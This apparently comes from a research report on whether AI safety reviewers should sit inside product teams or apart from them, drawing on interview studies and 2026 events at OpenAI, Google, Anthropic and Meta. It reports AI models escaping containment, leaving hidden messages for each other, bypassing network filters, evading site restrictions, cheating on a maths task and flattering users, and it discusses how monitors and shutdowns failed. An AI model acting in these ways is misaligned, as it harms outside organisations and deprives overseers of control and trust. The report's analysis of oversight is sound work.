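Even ethics staff who worked inside a product team depended on its cooperation for access to the project. The scientist who joined three months before a release belonged to an ethics team that had tried embedding its staff in several product teams. The product teams brought them in at different stages and showed them different amounts of the project. Some gave them no way to test the product as customers would use it, so the ethics staff had to write programs to collect its outputs from outside.

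Trust between individuals was important in both arrangements, but frequent reorganisations broke up relationships that ethics staff had spent months building. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees, for example, had three different bosses during a three-month internship.

Embedded staff also had less independence. Those interviewed by Rakova and colleagues often had to express the value of their work in the product team's usual metrics, such as clicks, new users or customer losses. A safeguard could make these metrics worse.

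Central teams could be more consistent. Some built one set of measurements for the whole company, or added fairness tests to the system that engineers already used to compare versions of a product, so engineers saw the results without having to ask for a review. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) similarly found that staff were more likely to use central resources built into their existing tools. But engineers could still ignore the results, and Ahlawat and colleagues' interviewees often did not know how product teams had used them.

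It is less clear that central teams were more independent in practice. They had their own managers, but they still needed product teams to provide information and agree to changes. Several interviewees also thought that product managers should make the final decision, because ethics staff did not know enough about the other benefits and drawbacks. Central staff who hold this view may be no more willing to oppose a launch than embedded staff.

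*Adopting Embedded AI Through an Innovation Team* (2026) is based on 18 interviews and ten days of observing each of two teams at a large Norwegian financial organisation. Data scientists who had been internal consultants became full members of a temporary team developing an AI product, which made the team less dependent on outsiders. But a permanent team was going to take over the product, and the two teams had different plans, priorities and locations. The study concerns developers rather than reviewers, but embedding safety staff in a research group could similarly speed up work there while making coordination harder with the group that releases the model.

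### Problems found early

Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that reviews went well when a product was still an idea, because the staff's suggestions could shape its design. Product teams often waited until they had trained the model, and then had to hurry to make changes before the launch. One interviewee thought early contact would prevent most of the resulting anger. If so, late reviews may partly cause bad relations between the teams rather than result from them.

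*Making the Right Thing* (2025) describes practitioners who assessed several ideas for AI products together. They rejected some mainly for ethical reasons, before the company had spent much on development. This only works for problems that are visible before anyone builds the product, and a model's dangerous abilities may not appear until it has been trained.

At several of the organisations that Rakova and colleagues studied, employees volunteered to investigate possible bias in models due for release. The companies set up full-time responsible-AI teams only after seeing the results. The volunteers already worked there and found out about the models in time to examine them. But they did the work unpaid, sometimes at a risk to their careers, so a company could not count on it happening again.

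These accounts support early involvement more than embedding, because a central team could also review an idea at the start if the company required product teams to submit it. Ali and colleagues heard about a few companies with a similar process. Product teams had to complete an impact assessment at the beginning of development, and a committee then reviewed the most sensitive projects. Interviewees mostly liked the process.

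### Developers who avoid review

In a few cases that Ahlawat and colleagues describe, product teams made their own decisions about ethics without consulting the ethics team, some because they resented being told, as they saw it, what was right for their own product. Ethics staff sometimes had to repair or replace these teams' solutions because they didn't address the cause of the problem. Friction with reviewers could therefore take up time even when developers skipped the review.

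One interviewee said that release dates were sometimes kept secret from the ethics team, which made long projects hard to plan. The interviewee did not say whether product teams did this to avoid review.

Some staff saw no need to consult a responsible-AI team or had never heard of one at their company. Ali and colleagues interviewed a director at a large technology company who had never consulted its fairness team. He said that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was well managed, although academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. The researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some product managers have no working relationship with such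 a team at all.

Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, saw developers avoid review even though the reviewers were friendly and helpful. They spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at one technology organisation, and interviewed three data scientists and two members of its governance team. The governance team explained its goals, provided training and coached data scientists through the process. But one data scientist skipped the sections of a form on fairness and validation. Another team filled in its forms after finishing the work, so that it could show them to clients. When asked about possible concerns, one data scientist immediately said the project had none.

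Good relations were evidently not enough to get these developers to take part. They thought the process was irrelevant to their work and less important than client deadlines. Stricter rules might have produced more completed forms without making anyone think harder about the answers.

Nahar and colleagues then tried to make the risks feel more relevant. In a study with 29 practitioners, they used AI to write surprising stories about harm that each participant's own system might cause. Participants who read these stories spent about ten times as long identifying possible harms as those who read more ordinary ones, and they thought of more kinds of harm. The study did not test whether participants later built safer products, but it suggests that a company could get developers more involved in review without changing whom the reviewers report to.

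Most of these accounts come from reviewers, who may blame product teams for problems that they themselves helped to cause. Engineers asked one of Ali and colleagues' interviewees what score a model needed in a fairness test, and often there was no clear answer. A developer might reasonably describe that as a vague demand rather than a neglected warning. For *Fairness-in-the-Workflow*, Yan, Harvey and colleagues (2025) interviewed 11 developers of recommendation systems at seven large technology companies. These developers also said that they had too little time for fairness work, and that the lack of a common language made it hard to discuss with other teams.

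### Speed, failures and severe risks

Almost none of these studies measured how long reviews took or how many failures they prevented. Rakova and colleagues' interviewees said that fixing problems before a launch was much cheaper than fixing them afterwards, but they gave no figures and were using this argument to justify their work to managers.

Some accounts show how companies traded safety for speed. Ethics and product teams sometimes agreed to spread fixes over several releases instead of finishing them all before the first. Other teams chose quick fixes that caused new problems. One company introduced a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke some of its other systems.

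Some interviewees who worked on generative AI told Ahlawat and colleagues that their companies had known about faults before release but had not prioritized fixing them. Those faults later dominated the news. More reviewers, or reviewers with better access, would not have prevented these failures, because the companies already knew about the faults.

Much of this research concerns fairness and privacy in older kinds of AI. Severe risks, such as a model helping someone make a weapon, might get more attention from executives than a difference in accuracy between groups of users. But they may be harder to demonstrate before anyone is harmed, and companies may compete harder to release the most capable model. Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether the findings apply to companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and call for studies of how staff work there.

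## Reorganisations at AI companies and what followed them

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI placed its safety teams under a research executive, while Google moved about 90 people who assess the risks of its models out of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and into the division that deals with governments. In the same period, several companies disclosed that their models had broken into outside computer systems during tests. Most of the evidence comes from OpenAI because it has published more than the other companies about what it changed and what went wrong.

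### OpenAI's safety teams since 2023

By the end of 2023, OpenAI had three teams working on safety. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Outlines “Preparedness Framework” to Systematically Track and Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Safety Systems dealt with misuse of current models, Superalignment worked on future models far more capable than people, and a new Preparedness team evaluated dangers from the most advanced models. In a statement for that year's AI Safety Summit in Britain, OpenAI said Preparedness would complement its existing teams.

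OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team in May 2024, less than a year after creating it, when the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. The company said that spreading the team's members across its research groups would help it meet its safety goals. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, but Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". A company can neglect a safety team in this way regardless of whom the team reports to.

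OpenAI's next large reorganisation came in July 2026. Mark Chen wanted it to give safety staff an earlier role in decisions. Mia Glaese became Vice President of Research and Safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan pointed out that this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. This makes it harder to learn from comparing the months before and after July, because the safety team did not simply go from independent to embedded.

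### The dispute over the Preparedness team

A month later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological risks and cybersecurity. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before it sold shares to the public.

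OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, whom it described as head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, admitted that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing.

The two sides agree that OpenAI has divided the work by subject, and disagree mainly about whether what remains is still a team. Constantin's more substantial objection was that no single team now had an overview of all the work. OpenAI could answer that Jain has one. Jain could play a role like that of the safety lead in the experiments with AI agents, if the job comes with similar authority over the whole product. That role would matter most for risks that cross subjects, such as a model that is good at hacking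 and also ignores the limits of its task.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consists of leaders from different parts of the company. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends which safeguards a model needs before release. Leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, so the group cannot block a release on its own. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

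In May 2026, OpenAI published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how its practices matched new laws in California and the European Union. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. The new framework applies mainly to models the company has released, and covers internal use only in some cases, where a model might get around oversight. This limit mattered because the company's most serious incident of the year happened in an internal test, and the main model involved was one it did not plan to release.

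By November, the advisory group also had a role in disclosure. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes the company's new safety document. Under it, the group may check decisions at each stage of a model's development, and the board committee supervises. Any employee can propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and the group settles any disagreement. These powers do not include a veto over releases.

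### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A small launch in 2025 shows in unusual detail how OpenAI handled an objection from its own reviewers. On Thursday 24 April, the company began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see there was a problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

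In OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company described the checks that the update had passed:

- Automated tests measured its ability in maths, coding and conversation, and aspects of its personality.
- Experienced staff spent time talking to it, which the company informally called "vibe checks".
- Safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users.
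- A small number of ChatGPT users tried the model, and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of other users.

The automated tests looked good, and the users in the trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly reported. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but OpenAI had no launch test for it. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but that work had not become part of the launch process.

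OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update, and a week later described that decision as "the wrong call".

The good results misled OpenAI partly because the trial shared a weakness with the model's training. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thinks this and other changes weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check. The trial then judged the model partly by the same kind of ratings. If people tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and also do better in the trial. The National Research Council had the same worry about shared test tools.

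In the escaped-defect model, s was high because the testers could see the whole product, and r was in the middle because they partly recognised the fault. Their doubts did not lead to a fix before release, so a was zero, and the values of s and r made no difference.

It is less clear that the testers should have had the power to stop the launch, because they could not yet explain why they were uneasy. The post-mortem also does not report how often testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out well. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. If the testers had been uneasy about all five, only one was bad, and each objection led to a two-week delay, the company would have lost eight weeks to false alarms in order to stop one bad update. It would have lost no time to false alarms if they had been uneasy only about the bad one.

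Launching quickly saved no time in this case. If OpenAI had held the update for two weeks while somebody wrote a test for sycophancy, users would have kept the old version in the meantime. Instead, a growing share of them had the faulty version for about five days, and they were back on the old one within a week. OpenAI also had to investigate, apologise and change its procedures. This supports the claim that checks before a launch can take less effort than repairs after it, although this repair was quick because OpenAI could restore the previous version.

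This case does not show whether an independent safety team would have done better. OpenAI described the testers as experienced model designers, so they were probably close to the developers in knowledge and outlook. Independent reviewers might have objected more strongly, or they might have missed the change in tone because they knew the model less well.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and user trials looked good. It also planned to let some volunteers try certain updates before launch. These changes gave more weight to evidence based on judgement without moving anybody to a new team. They take less effort than a reorganisation, but they depend on the same leaders acting differently the next time test results look good.

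### Incidents and pauses in 2026

In early July 2026, AI models escaped an internal cybersecurity test at OpenAI and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that staff could measure their full hacking ability, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. 日本時事新聞 reports that supposedly isolated agents used an internal service for software packages to leave each other messages and reach the internet. The service became unstable and failed on 4 July, and OpenAI began treating the matter as a security incident the next day.

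The incident came before the reorganisation under Glaese, which became public on 10 July. The table lists OpenAI's changes alongside its main incidents and pauses.

| Date in 2026 | Change in structure or procedure | Incident, pause or cancelled release |
|---|---|---|
| June | – | An agent gets around restrictions on an Australian government statistics site |
| Early July | – | Models break into Hugging Face |
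| 10 July | News that safety teams will report to Glaese | – |
| End of July | Preparedness work divided by subject | – |
| 18 August | New rules for monitoring and stopping training | OpenAI announces a two-week training pause |
| 20 September | – | A model in training reaches an outside chatbot, and a second pause begins |
| Late September | Guidelines on safety documentation for training | OpenAI reportedly cancels the release of a model |
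| 1 October | – | The second pause ends |
| October | OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers | – |
| 16–18 November | Outside assessors, and an account of staged review | – |

Only the incident of 20 September clearly happened after both of July's changes. OpenAI disclosed others in September, including agents that used access keys they found online to get Census Bureau data, and a model that published a researcher's password-like token while trying to cheat on a mathematical task. Disclosure dates are a poor guide to when incidents happened. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the Australian incident took place in June, but the authorities heard about it only in September. Sorting incidents by the date of the news would wrongly count that one against the new structure.

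In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and feedback, on the latest model it planned to release. It also held back its largest planned training run. Under new rules described in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, they must pause the run immediately.

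The September incident was an early test of these rules. A research agent found a gap in the filter meant to keep it offline and sent questions to a chatbot on the internet. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. The company detected the problem well within its target, but took about two hours longer to stop the run than the August rule seems to allow. Faster detection would have helped very little, because most of the delay came after a person had acknowledged the alert.

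OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It added two independent ways of blocking the connection and decided not to resume training the model involved. It has also built a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The 35 seconds do not include the time people spend looking at an alert and arguing about what it means, which a team's structure might affect.

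### What the pauses and monitoring cost

The two pauses covered different kinds of work and lasted about 25 days in total. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, a significant number of other jobs also had to wait until OpenAI had moved them to more secure systems. OpenAI prioritised moving safety and alignment research, so some of the work meant to reduce these risks had presumably stopped too.

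Monitoring also requires 20% more computing power during development, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. A company with a fixed number of chips, all in use, could then do about 17% less development work (1 ÷ 1.2 is 0.83). This is one of the few published figures for how much safety measures slow development at an AI company, but it measures the effect of a technical safeguard, which OpenAI could have adopted under any reporting line.

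Better containment before July might have taken less time than the pauses did, but there is no estimate of how long it would have taken to find and close the gaps. OpenAI had no strong reason to look for them until after July.

In late September, OpenAI gave up a planned release, according to Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). A personal newsletter, Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026), attributes the decision to concerns raised by the company's own researchers. If so, internal doubts stopped a launch in 2026, which they had not done in 2025. Recent security incidents may explain this better than the reorganisation does, even though Chen wanted safety staff to have more influence on launches. The doubts in 2025 were about tone, while those in 2026 followed several real break-ins, and executives who had just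 had to explain the Hugging Face incident would probably have listened to safety concerns from almost anyone.

### Staged review and safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that a company should have structured safety documentation before it continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument about how much risk a system poses. Aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases. OpenAI described safety cases for AI as a goal it was working towards, because new abilities are hard to predict.

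OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. A safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | Main protections |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees, in their ordinary work | The model's own alignment, automatic filters, monitoring |
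| External deployment | Customers and the public | Alignment, filters, investigation of misuse afterwards |

At the research stage, OpenAI does not trust a model's training to prevent harm, so it keeps the model off the internet and uses its strongest models to look for ways it could escape. Before the internal stage, where a model can reach the internet, the company's source code and its Slack messages, the model must pass tests of its alignment and of how easily staff can monitor it. At the external stage, outside organisations also test the most capable models.

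This system starts review earlier than a single check before launch would. Both the July and September incidents involved models at the research stage, so a launch review would have come too late. Each extra review could add delay, but a problem found at the first stage affects fewer people and should be easier to fix. OpenAI has not published how long the reviews take or how many models have failed one.

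The system also depends on seeing what a model is doing, partly by reading the reasoning it writes as it works. Fortune notes that this text is not always an accurate record of a model's goals. If future models write down less of their reasoning, or mislead readers about it, reviewers at every stage will see less of what the models are doing.

### Outside assessors and dismissed researchers

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as participants. OpenAI calls their staff embedded because they work at its offices. Unlike an embedded safety team, they have other employers and so do not report to OpenAI's managers.

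The arrangement is meant to combine the access of insiders with the independence of outsiders. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said it gives assessors too little access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said the assessors' work had a narrow scope and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo described a list of approved employees. Its assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. None of the assessors can read the company's Slack messages, although OpenAI's own models can once they reach the internal stage.

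OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list, which helps if they know whom to ask for. But an engineer with a private worry is less likely to mention it if the company will hear about the conversation. Von Arx valued interviews because employees can tell assessors what outsiders are missing.

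The outside assessors started about a month after OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and one, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for METR, which published its own report on the incident. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the company's safety bodies that they had acted in good faith and within its norms at the time. They said the rules for dealing with outside organisations were still being written during the investigation, and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to the assessors and to set out clearly how employees may work with them.

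The letter gives only one side of an employment dispute, and its writers were no longer at the company to see how colleagues behaved. If they are right about the fear, reviewers could be learning less from developers and from each other without any change to the organisation chart.

### Google's move in the other direction

*The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) announced changes at Google DeepMind on 5 August 2026, with Demis Hassabis stepping down as chief executive. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) describes a major restructuring that followed delayed models and the departure of several well-known staff.

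Later that month, DIGITIMES reported in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) that a responsibility team of about 90 people would leave DeepMind in early September and join Google's global affairs organisation. The team assesses the risks of Google's Gemini models, including chemical, biological and nuclear threats, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026).

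The managers who build Gemini no longer control the team, so the move seems to make it more independent. Some people inside Google worried that the move would have the opposite effect and leave the team less able to spot risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* also mentions fears about access.

Both worries make sense if independence means freedom from anyone with an interest in the answer. Global affairs handles lobbying and public policy. Its leaders don't have to ship a model on time, but they have to persuade governments that Google's models are safe, and an alarming risk assessment would make that harder. The team may have traded one conflict of interest for another and moved further from the engineers who know most about the models. But staff who deal with regulators may also have a strong interest in finding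 a problem before a government does.

OpenAI's change in July attracted the opposite worry, that safety staff would be too close to research. Both worries could be right, because in the escaped-defect model moving a team closer to research tends to raise s and lower r, moving it away does the reverse, and either move could make things worse. It would help to know whether Google's team kept its access to models in training after September, and who can now overrule its findings.

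### Anthropic and Meta

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 gave the final decision on releasing a model to the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer". Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, held that role, so he was responsible for both research and safety, as Glaese was at OpenAI. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 left the decision to a leadership team, which could approve a model or ask for more tests and safeguards. Both policies predate the incidents of 2026.

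eWeek reports that models from both companies also got into real organisations' systems during evaluations. At Anthropic the cause was different from OpenAI's. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic's models did not escape from their test environment, because somebody had accidentally given them internet access. Anthropic has since said that it would bring in outside assessors too, NPR reports.

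Similar incidents at three companies suggest a common cause, such as models' hacking skills improving faster than the security of the tests. They do not show that structure is irrelevant, because executives made the final decision on releases at all three companies under the published policies. None of these cases shows what a separate safety body with the authority to block releases would have done.

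### Comparing the months before and after

OpenAI's models also changed while the company was reorganising. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. It is therefore more likely than its predecessors to escape from a test, however well OpenAI organises its safety staff. This alone could explain any rise in incidents after July, while the new isolation and monitoring would explain any fall at least as well as Glaese's appointment would.

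Monitoring also changed which incidents OpenAI could count. After July it extended its monitors to cover far more of its models' work with tools, and it now says it looks for misbehaviour without waiting for staff to report it. Suppose a company had ten real incidents in the first half of a year and noticed 30% of them, then had six in the second half and noticed 80%. Its records would show a rise from three incidents to about five, even though the real number had fallen by 40%. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the newest models were becoming harder to monitor, which could cause the opposite error, because a company that detects a smaller share of incidents will record fewer of them even if the real number stays the same.

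Companies also control much of what the public learns. OpenAI publishes reports on its own incidents, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, issued separate findings on Hugging Face. But Transluce, not OpenAI, reported that agents apparently linked to OpenAI had tried to break into a US Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and the department found no evidence that the attempt affected its site or data. A company that disclosed less would look safer, which would give its rivals a reason to disclose less too.

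Staff may eventually become so used to minor incidents that they stop treating them as warnings, as happened at NASA with O-ring damage. So far, OpenAI has reacted strongly to each serious incident by pausing work and rewriting its rules. Those reactions make its record harder to interpret, because the company never kept the same structure and rules for more than a few weeks between July and November.

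## Data and study designs that could test the question

OpenAI's own records would allow a much better comparison of the company before and after July 2026 than press reports and company statements, which are poor evidence for this purpose. Engineers at any large AI company use software to track changes, request approval and report faults, which means much of the data already exists.

### Records that companies already hold

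Gomez and colleagues list sources an internal auditor might use, including organisation charts, internal reports, incident records, staff interviews and system logs. These seven records look most useful for comparing review structures.

| Record | What it would measure | What outsiders usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Dated organisation charts | Whom each reviewer worked for when they made a decision | Senior appointments and large reorganisations |
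| Review tickets with dates and decisions | Waiting time, working time, share of requests refused | Almost nothing |
| Findings raised and fixed | The chance that a finding leads to a fix (a in the escaped-defect formula) | Selected test results, published with a new model |
| Overruled objections | How often leaders go ahead against advice, and how often the advice was right | Leaks and a few post-mortems |
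| Rollbacks (reversed releases) | Change failure rate and recovery time | Those that customers notice |
| Incident and near-miss logs | Failures, and faults that almost caused one | Incidents that companies or victims disclose |
| Staff surveys | Whether people feel able to raise a concern | Almost nothing |

A researcher could match dated organization charts to logs of who changed what, much as Nagappan and colleagues did for Windows Vista. The researcher would also need to know who set each reviewer's pay and budget.

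For review tickets, DORA suggests measuring how long changes wait for outside approval and what share of them need it, separately for low-, medium- and high-risk changes. Separating waiting time from time spent reviewing also helps. If a review takes ten days but reviewers work on it for only two, the company may need more reviewers rather than a different structure.

Accident inquiries rarely count false alarms, but a log of overruled objections would provide some of that data. If leaders overrule 50 objections in a year and the predicted fault appears after 10 of those releases, the reviewers were right in at least 20% of those cases. The true share may be higher, since some faults take years to appear. The log cannot show how often the objections that leaders accepted were right, because the company never released those models in their original form.

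### What California and the EU require

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies with yearly revenue above $500 million have these duties, among others:

- Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including the company's internal governance, and justify any material change to it within 30 days.
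- With each new model, summarise the risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.
- Report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.
- Let staff who deal with these risks report serious dangers anonymously, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

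The published frameworks are useful for tracking changes in official rules. The other records are much less accessible, because the law exempts incident reports, internal-use assessments and staff reports from California's public records act. From 2027 the state will produce yearly incident summaries, but it will combine and anonymise the data, so researchers won't be able to use them to compare companies' structures.

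The law also defines incidents narrowly. Most of its categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, except in tests designed to provoke that behaviour. The law did not cover the OpenAI break-in, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). A study that relied on legally reported incidents could therefore have missed the most prominent AI failure of the year.

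These rules may change soon. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, the state announced its next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*).

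Companies that follow the European Commission's voluntary code of practice produce more of the relevant records. They tell the EU's AI Office how they decided to go ahead with a model, whether outside evaluators influenced the decision, and what access and resources their own evaluators had. They must also keep track of key decisions about risk, and their incident reports should include any relevant pattern of near misses. The code mentions anonymous surveys only as one possible sign of a healthy risk culture. Enforcement of the underlying law begins on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

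The AI Office normally receives these reports unredacted, while the public gets a summary at most. Researchers working with the office could therefore compare companies in ways that outsiders can't. They would still have to ask separately for review tickets or a count of overruled objections, because neither California nor the EU specifically requires them.

### What the proposals from 2026 would add

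Several proposals concern companies' internal use of their own models, where the year's best-known incidents began. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), Charnock, Moreno and colleagues suggest that companies report what share of changes to their training process a human expert reviews, and how the review is done. Companies would report every 90 days, or sooner if their internal use changed significantly. Like review coverage in the studies of open-source software, the share would measure how much people review but not how well.

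Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose measuring quality by the share of deliberately planted flaws that get past both AI monitors and people. They would also measure the time from an AI agent's action to an alert, from the alert to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. In OpenAI's September incident, nearly all of the delay came between the review and the fix.

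Other proposals deal with resources. In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three measures (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well people can oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that an independent auditor verify how computing power is divided. Their example disclosure allocates 64% of computing power to research that makes models more capable and 4% to other research. Verified figures like these would have shown how much of the promised fifth of computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team received.

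Verification is difficult because companies control access. Charnock and colleagues admit that a company could understate its risks if nobody outside can check. METR had unusual access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that evidence had been redacted. Pistillo and colleagues add that a planned check of the computing power devoted to safety was dropped midway through the assessment. Anthropic plans to give future outside assessors access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

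None of the measures in these proposals records whom reviewers work for, so even if a company published all these measures, outsiders couldn't tell whether embedded or independent reviewers did better.

### Why serious incidents are too rare

Even a complete public list of serious incidents would reveal little for years about how team structure affects failure rates. Suppose a company averages six serious incidents a year, and a reorganisation cuts the true rate to three. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, the yearly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average.

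With T years of data on each side of the change, the expected counts are 6T and 3T. The expected difference is 3T, and its standard error is √(6T + 3T), or 3√T. For an 80% chance of a significant result in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the expected difference must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). Setting 3T equal to 2.8 × 3√T gives √T = 2.8, so the company would need about 7.8 years of data before the change and the same after it.

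With one year on each side of the reorganisation, the same approximation gives a 17% chance of detecting the improvement. If the reorganisation prevented only a quarter of incidents, the study would need about 37 years on each side. Incidents also tend to come in groups, since one gap in a test environment can let out several models, and this would lengthen the study further.

A study can be shorter if it counts more frequent events. If a company logged 60 near misses a year and a reorganisation halved that number, nine or ten months of data from each side of the change would be enough to detect the drop. This assumes that staff log near misses equally well before and after the change, which is doubtful.

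### Comparing teams that moved with teams that did not

If a company reorganises only some of its teams, researchers can use the others to estimate what might have happened without the change. For example, a company might move safety reviewers into half of its research groups. If average lead time then falls from 20 days to 14 in those groups and from 18 days to 15 in the others, the move cut lead time by an estimated three days (six minus three). Economists call this method difference in differences.

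This comparison assumes that without the move, both sets of groups would have improved by the same amount. Companies often break this assumption by reorganising teams that have just had failures. For example, a group that averages four failures a quarter might have nine in one quarter, mostly through bad luck. If managers then move its reviewers and the next quarter brings four failures, the move will seem to have prevented five, although the group has only returned to its usual rate.

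A researcher can check whether the two sets of groups had similar trends for a year or two before the change. Similar trends make the assumption more believable but don't prove it. It is better to move groups in stages and draw lots for the order. Groups that are still waiting then serve as the comparison, and recent failures can't influence which groups move first.

The groups also have to be separate enough that a change in one doesn't affect the others. If the embedded reviewers previously served the whole company, the remaining groups may wait longer for reviews after losing them, which would make the move look better than it was. The method doesn't work when a company moves everybody at once.

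### Assigning reviewers at random

A company could also assign reviewers to projects by lottery without changing its organisation chart. On average, the projects in each arrangement would then be equally difficult and have equally cautious managers. The Gujarat experiment did this with auditors and factories, but it changed several things at once.

An AI company could separate two of them, daily contact and control over pay, by using all four combinations:

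| | Project head decides reviewer's pay | Separate safety head decides reviewer's pay |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer works with the team every day | Embedded | Close but independent |
| Reviewer comes only for scheduled reviews | Distant but dependent | Separate |

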